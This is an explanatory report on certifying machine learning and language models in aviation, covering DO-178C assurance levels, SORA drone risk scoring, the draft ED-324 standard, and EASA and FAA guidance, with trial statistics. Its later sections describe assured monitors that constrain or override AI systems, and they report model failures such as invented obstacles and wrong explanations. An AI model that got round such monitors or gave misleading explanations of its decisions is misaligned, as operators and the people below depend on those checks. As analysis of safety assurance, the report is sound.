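Engineers start with a functional hazard assessment, which identifies each function on the aircraft and what could happen if it were lost or went wrong, according to a glossary by The Air Current, an aviation news service. Engineers class each failure by severity, and the class sets the function's development assurance level, from A to E. For software, the level determines how many of DO-178C's objectives the developers must meet. One objective is to show that the finished program complies with its written requirements.

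| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour | Level | Objectives | Code that tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A | 71 | Every statement, decision and condition |
| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries, or a crew too overloaded to cope | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 | Every statement and decision |
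| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 | Every statement |
| Minor | Slightly more work or slightly less margin | 1 in 1,000 (a guideline) | D | 26 | No set amount |
| No safety effect | None | No limit | E | 0 | No set amount |

These rates apply to large airliners and cover all causes of a failure combined. The limits for small aeroplanes are less strict. For the simplest class, with one piston engine, FAA guidance allows one catastrophic failure per million flight hours and accepts level C software.

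The largest step in the table is between levels C and D. At level D, developers must write requirements and test the software against them, but they don't have to measure how much of the code their tests exercised. Software whose inner workings nobody can read is therefore easiest to introduce at level D.

### Three functions and their likely levels

The DO-178C level depends on what the software does in the aircraft, so the same language model could need level D in one role and level A in another. The classifications below are illustrative, because an applicant and the regulator have to agree on each one.

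| Function | Serious error | Likely severity | Likely level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion adviser, with time to check | Recommends a closed runway, and the crew notices | Minor | D |
| Diversion adviser, without time to check | Gives wrong advice, and the crew follows it | Major or worse | C or higher |
| Drone site selector | Lands the drone on people | Hazardous or worse | A or B |
| Automatic lander in a passenger aircraft | Crashes the aircraft | Catastrophic | A |

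The adviser has a precedent in a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who works for Collins, describes the network. Collins and the FAA treated it as level D because it only makes recommendations and a pilot always decides. They chose a harmless function so that they could work out what evidence a neural network needs without putting flights at risk.

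A poor choice of cruising altitude mostly wastes fuel, but a poor choice of diversion airport may leave a damaged aircraft with too little runway. LeRAAT's advice would therefore fit level D only where the crew can realistically check it. They could check it if they suspected a fuel leak in the cruise, but probably not on final approach to Seattle with failing hydraulics. A designer could keep level D by having LeRAAT switch off below a certain height, but the crew would then lose its advice when they are busiest.

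The automatic lander differs from most level A functions because it acts only after something else has gone wrong. Suppose that a pilot becomes incapacitated once in a million flight hours, and that the lander then fails once in 100 attempts. The combined rate is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁸ per flight hour

An emergency system can therefore add a great deal of safety without being nearly perfect. But this calculation leaves out activations when there is no emergency. An automatic landing system that takes over from a healthy pilot and cannot be switched off endangers a normal flight, so its activation and disconnect functions need the strictest treatment. Similarly, a drone's landing-site selector can choose a bad site in a real emergency, or force a landing after a false alarm when the drone could have flown home.

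### Where a trained network breaks the chain of evidence

Under DO-178C, developers divide each requirement into smaller ones until a programmer can turn them into code. A programmer can code and test "reject runways shorter than 1,400 metres", but not "choose the safest field", because nobody has defined "safest" for every field. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a trained network's intended behaviour comes from its training data, not from statements of what it "shall" do. EASA (2026) likewise says, in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, that passing requirements down from system to part may never fully describe what a learned model does.

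Developers must also trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and trace the code back to the requirements. Tracing backwards exposes code that meets no requirement and might do something unwanted. A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The vision-language model that guided a simulated drone through corridors had 11 billion weights, and no reviewer could identify which ones make it avoid people.

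Structural coverage measures how much of the program the tests have exercised. Take the rule "divert if fuel is low and the weather is bad". At level A, testers must show that each condition can change the result by itself, which takes three tests: both conditions true, only the fuel condition false, and only the weather condition false. If a test is missing, part of the logic has never run in the way that matters. A typical unit in a neural network instead computes

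*y* = max(0, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

where the *x* values are inputs and the *w* values and *b* are learned numbers. The same few lines of code run for every image. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, a single test case can therefore reach 100% coverage. The figure would be just as high for a network that mistook a crowd for paving.

Worst-case execution time is the longest that a piece of software can take on its own computer. A simple image network causes little trouble here, because it does the same number of calculations for every image. A language model runs its network once for each token, and the length of its answer varies. A limit on the length gives

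longest response = time to read the input + largest number of tokens × longest time per token

If processing the input takes at most one second and generating each token takes at most 0.04 seconds, a limit of 100 tokens guarantees a response within five seconds. However, the limit may cut off an answer before it gives a landing site, so the aircraft still needs a default action. The calculation also works only on a computer reserved for the task, because no developer can measure the worst case for a shared cloud server reached by radio link.

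Randomness is a smaller obstacle than it first appears. The Air Current notes that a frozen model, one that no longer learns, can give the same output for the same input on suitable hardware. A language model can come close to this if it always picks the highest-scoring token and runs alone on fixed hardware. Repeatability makes a test meaningful, but the answers can still be wrong.

Developers must also show that the model on the aircraft behaves like the one they trained. They usually train it on large computers, then convert it to run on a small one. Under EASA's guidance, as Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, developers must document the conversion, show that it does no harm, and do a new analysis if they later change the computer. A commercial model that its maker updates remotely could meet that condition only if the maker agreed to keep one version unchanged.

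### How SORA treats a drone

Most small drones never go through this process. In Europe, regulators assess many higher-risk drone flights with the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), which scores the whole operation instead of classifying each function separately.

The operator first finds a ground risk class from the drone's size and speed and the number of people below. A one-metre drone flying slowly over a city with 20,000 people per square kilometre starts in class 6. A proven way to soften the impact, such as a well-tested parachute, can lower this by up to two classes. An air risk class reflects the chance of meeting other aircraft. The two classes together give a level from I to VI. With the parachute and little other traffic, the city flight would be level III, which corresponds to losing control at most about once in 1,000 flight hours.

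The level then determines how strictly the operator must meet safety objectives in areas such as maintenance, crew training and drone design. The operator can declare that it meets an objective if the demands are low, but the authority expects supporting evidence if they are higher. For the strictest demands, an independent body must check that evidence.

Unlike the requirements for an airliner's software, those for a site selector based on a language model depend on whether the operator claims that it reduces the risk to people on the ground. An operator who makes that claim has to support it, and the 20 city landings of Ortiz and colleagues would be poor support because five did not end safely. Without the claim, the safety case rests on the parachute and the geofence, and the selector only has to avoid increasing that risk. SORA sets separate requirements for keeping the drone out of neighbouring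 areas, so for a system like DroneServer the quality of the geofence would matter more than the quality of the model.

This makes low-risk drone flights a realistic place to start. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* similarly recommends gaining early experience with drones, cargo flights and experimental aircraft.

### Observed failures against these expectations

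The experiments described so far produced four kinds of failure that matter for certification.

| Failure | Example | What developers would have to show | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable answers | 31% of model-task combinations in *AeroCopilotBench* had both successes and failures | The same conditions give the same result | No random draws, fixed hardware |
| Unbounded delay | 5% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers took longer than AESOP's limit of 4.3 seconds | A response within a stated time, even in the worst case | A length limit, a local computer and a default action |
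| Invented obstacles | GPT-5 cancelled a landing because of birds that were not there | A known error rate across all expected conditions | A check by a different kind of sensor |
| Omitted steps | Twelve models handled an electrical fire correctly in 19 of 360 runs | Every required step is complete | Ordinary code that holds the checklist |

Engineers can largely solve delay, as the previous sections described. They can also remove random sampling, but a small change in the image may still change the answer. For example, slightly wider image crops made InternVL 2.5 reject a clear roof. An assessor would see this sensitivity as a serious weakness, whatever the average score.

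Omitted steps are the easiest failure to handle under the existing rules. The requirements are written in the handbook, so a test can show that the model does not meet them. The remedy, a checklist in ordinary code, also fits DO-178C because developers can trace it line by line.

Invented obstacles are harder, because no written requirement separates a pipe from a bird in every possible photograph. The developer needs statistical evidence of how often the model makes this mistake in the places where the drone will fly. EASA asks applicants in its guidance to define those places and conditions precisely. mefby's blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), which summarises the opening chapters of EASA's latest draft, describes this definition as a "proxy" for traceability. The developer shows that the system was built and tested for the situation, instead of tracing its answer to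 a rule.

A developer can list the conditions that a camera watching a runway will face, such as distance, angle, light and rain. A language model is supposed to handle hazards that nobody has listed, and the more its developers restrict the conditions to test it, the less of that advantage remains.

EASA also expects explanations that give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" about how an application produces its results, according to the definition that Bezzecchi and colleagues quote. Language models easily produce understandable explanations, but those explanations can be wrong, as Phi-3.5-Vision's reason for landing in a skateboard park was.

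### How many trials would be enough

The 3/*n* rule from the previous section comes from a short calculation. If a system fails in a share *p* of its trials, the chance that *n* independent trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

For 20 trials without a failure, the exact formula gives about 14%. A drone that landed safely in all 20 trials could still fail in about one emergency in seven.

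| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 |
| 1 in a billion | About 3 billion |

A single failure raises the number of trials needed to about 474,000 if testers want to rule out a failure rate of one in 100,000 or higher. Five of GPT-5's 20 landings were not safe, which is consistent with a true failure rate between about 9% and 49%.

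Running 300,000 simulated landings is feasible. At roughly 113 seconds of waiting for GPT-5 per landing, they would take about 390 days one after another, or four days with 100 running at once. Making the landings independent and realistic is much harder. If testers used 1,000 places and flew 300 landings at each, and the model always did the same thing at a given place, they would have only 1,000 independent trials, and the bound would be 0.3% instead of 0.001%. Even that bound would apply only to places like those in the simulator.

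DO-178C itself does not assign software a failure rate. Hardware can fail at random, but a programming error produces the same wrong result whenever certain conditions arise, and nobody knows how often they will. Engineers therefore cannot treat level A software in a safety calculation as a part that fails once in a billion hours. They use the standard's objectives to keep errors out, and use probabilities mainly for hardware failures and outside events.

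Much of the confidence in Garmin's Autoland comes from its design rather than from test flights. Even if all 800 early test flights had ended in perfect landings, they alone would show only that the failure rate was probably below about 0.4%. Regulators could also examine the requirements, the code and the tests that connect them.

Reviewers have much less to read with a trained network, so they have to rely more on test statistics. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA asks applicants for measurable limits on how much worse a model may perform on new data, and the FAA wants the expected error and the confidence in that estimate. The table helps explain why regulators begin with minor hazards. A few thousand good trials could support a claim of about one failure in 1,000, but nobody can run three billion realistic ones. The comparison is rough because the severity limits are per flight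 hour and the trial results are per use.

Emergency functions need fewer trials than the severity table suggests, because they are rarely active. If a drone needs an emergency landing once in 10,000 flight hours and its site selector fails in 1% of those landings, the selector fails in an emergency once in a million flight hours. Testers would need about 300 failure-free landings to support the 1% figure. They would also have to show that the system stays inactive the rest of the time.

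### ED-324, the first standard for machine learning in aircraft

*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) calls existing standards such as DO-178 insufficient for AI, because data replaces requirements as the basis of development. A joint committee of two standards organisations, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, has been working on a standard for AI since 2019. The standard will have two names, ED-324 and ARP6983. EUROCAE (2026) calls it the first international standard on developing and certifying AI built into aircraft and ground equipment.

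ED-324 is still a draft. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments between August and mid-September 2025. Slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) from that August gave a target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's web page, now gives 31 December 2026 and lists the next meeting for 7 December.

The draft standard adds a stage to ordinary development, which engineers usually draw as a V, with requirements going down one side and tests coming up the other. The draft turns the V into a W. In the first V, developers set requirements for the model, collect and check the data, train the model, and test it on data it has not seen. In the second, they build the trained model into aircraft software and hardware, where DO-178C still applies, and show that it performs as it did before. The draft also adds a level between the aircraft system and its individual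 parts, called a "machine learning constituent", which groups a model with the software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. Engineers can then set requirements for the group and test it as one unit.

The first version covers only frozen models trained by supervised learning, meaning from examples labelled with the right answer. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that it is also limited to levels C and D, because the committee could not agree on guidance for levels A and B.

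Language models probably fall outside this scope because their makers train them first to predict the next token in huge amounts of text, and often then by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. The committee plans a separate report on reinforcement learning for June 2027. Even if the committee broadened its definition to include language models, an airline or drone maker that bought access to a commercial model could not supply the training data records that are central to the standard.

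A small network that labels roofs, roads and people in a camera image fits these rules much better, because its developers can freeze it, describe its training images and measure its errors. The landing system NeuroSymLand combines such a network with rules in program code. This makes it a better candidate for certification than a vision-language model, though nobody has put it through the process. A language model that only helps draft the rules before the flight also raises fewer problems, provided people review and test them.

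### EASA's proposals

EASA began with non-binding concept papers. EASA (2024) describes the second of these, from March 2024, as guidance for AI that assists people and AI that takes decisions under human oversight. The agency sorts AI systems by how much authority people hand over:

| AI level | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person, with help from the AI | LeRAAT |
| 2 | The AI acts, but a person supervises and can override it | A model running checklists under a real captain's eye |
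| 3A | The AI has full authority, and a person steps in when alerted | DroneServer |
| 3B | The AI has full authority, with no person involved | The drone site selector of Ortiz and colleagues |

Ramos Silva and Burke themselves place DroneServer in level 3A, while the placements of the other examples are approximate. These levels measure something different from development assurance levels, though the two are easy to confuse. An adviser at AI level 1 could need strict assurance if a crew has no time to check its advice, and a fully automatic system could need little if it cannot hurt anyone.

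On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, a formal proposal for rules. EASA says it sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the consultation ran for three months. Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) says the proposal covers AI levels 1 and 2 and models that learn from labelled or unlabelled data. The proposal is a general framework, and a second one, planned for 2026, is to set requirements for particular areas such as aircraft design or air traffic control.

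That second proposal does not appear to have been published. EASA's paper for the September 2026 conference does not list it among the agency's recent work. In the same week, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency was moving towards requirements for each area, while companies demonstrated AI systems for the cockpit at its event in Cologne.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA handles early applications case by case. At first, it will accept only models trained offline by supervised learning, and only for parts below levels A and B. A network must meet the full requirements of its assigned level, even if it is a small part of a larger system.

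EASA published a draft of its third concept paper, Proposed Issue 03, on 3 June 2026. According to EASA (2026), it adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge) and AI level 3. EASA set a deadline of 12 August for comments. The draft was still not in force in November.

This is the only regulator's guidance that addresses language models, according to Ramos Silva and Burke. They report that the draft treats a large general-purpose model as an off-the-shelf component, because whoever builds it into an aircraft cannot control how its maker designed it. The draft accepts such a model only up to development assurance level D, and only if it contributes to no hazard worse than a slight degradation, which is a minor hazard in the severity table.

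Ramos Silva and Burke conclude that a working version of DroneServer could not base any safety claim on its language model. Those claims would have to rest on an assured monitor and an assured means of stopping the drone. The draft describes a similar arrangement for AI level 3, where an independent system monitors the AI, constrains or overrides it, and alerts the operator. DroneServer's checks constrain the model but do not alert anyone.

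mefby describes another part of the draft that could help emergency systems. If an applicant shows that an AI system makes flying safer overall, a board at EASA could lower the required assurance level by one step, though not for the most catastrophic failures. Applied to a function that would normally need level C, this would bring it down to level D. It probably would not open the door to a language model, however, because the function's failures would still be major, and the draft as Ramos Silva and Burke report it limits language models by severity as well as by level.

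### The FAA's position

The FAA has started with individual projects instead of general rules. When an applicant proposes something new, the agency and the applicant agree in an "issue paper" on how to show that it meets existing regulations. Collins used this route for its altitude network. The company described the network's design, intended operating conditions, training data and test results, and the FAA approved the method of compliance.

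The FAA's 2024 roadmap sets out principles for such projects but no detailed requirements. The agency wants to begin with narrow functions at low assurance levels. Its initial approvals will cover only "learned" AI, which is frozen before use, and not "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. The FAA also warns against describing AI as if it were a person, because responsibility has to stay with the people who design the system. If a "virtual copilot" missed a step, that would be a design fault and not a crew error.

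The FAA has since described in meetings with industry the evidence it expects, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues:

- how closely the model's output matches the expected output
- how the model behaves both inside and outside its intended conditions
- the expected error on new inputs, and the statistical confidence in that figure
- how much the output changes when the input changes slightly
- whether the data cover all valid inputs

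The agency worries that ED-324 concentrates too much on the development process and too little on the finished model. Focusing on the finished model could suit language models slightly better than EASA's approach, since anyone with access to a model can test how it behaves, while only its maker knows how it was trained. The last item on the list would still be a problem, because nobody can cover every question a pilot might type or every scene below a drone the way a developer can cover the valid range of altitudes and weights for a cruise-level adviser.

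No later FAA guidance appears to address language models. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026), a report in the US transport department's repository, covers work that ended in September 2024. It describes uses such as collision avoidance as promising but reports continuing uncertainty about how to certify them.

Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for the manufacturers Leonardo, Collins and Airbus, warn that companies may have to certify the same system twice if the two regulators do not agree. They argue that the cost could keep useful safety systems out of aircraft.

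### Are the limits on language models too strict?

A limit to minor hazards rules out most of the decisions that researchers want language models to make. Choosing a field, picking a fallback plan and shutting down a burning electrical system can all have serious consequences. As Ramos Silva and Burke describe it, the limit would apply even to a model that had chosen well in 300,000 varied and realistic emergencies, just as it would to one that had never been tested. Pilots, by contrast, are licensed without anyone tracing their decisions to written requirements.

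The limit also depends little on what would happen without the system. A failing drone without a site selector may descend onto whatever is below it. If a language model halved the number of landings on roads, the remaining bad landings would still count as serious failures of the model, and the limit would rule out a system that saved lives. EASA's proposed allowance for an overall safety benefit addresses this problem but, as reported, seems too small to solve it for language models.

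An assured monitor does not fully solve the problem either, because a geofence does not separate good landing sites from bad ones within its boundary.

The test results so far, however, give regulators little reason to loosen their requirements. The best model in *AeroCopilotBench* failed in more than a quarter of its runs, and GPT-5 ended a quarter of its city flights without a safe landing. These rates are so high that the statistical details hardly affect the conclusion. The city flights also didn't compare GPT-5 with a simpler method, so the claim that a model would save lives remains untested.

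The comparison with pilots is also weak because a hidden mistake in one model would be present in every aircraft that used it. An operator that did not build the model could not find the cause or correct the mistake.

A model that only advises the crew can still be dangerous. EASA warns in its conference paper that people may trust AI too much or too little, and that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", which is consistent with the experiments on automation bias. A regulator that accepted level D for every advisory model would be relying on checks that busy crews often do not make.

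On this evidence, the limit is reasonable for passenger aircraft. A language model could still find passages in manuals, summarise the weather or compare airports while the crew has time to check its output, and regulators would learn how such systems behave in service. The case for an exception is stronger for small drones that would otherwise land blindly. Regulators could ask for a direct comparison with the existing failsafe and with simple rules in the same emergencies, and use the results to decide whether the model may choose.
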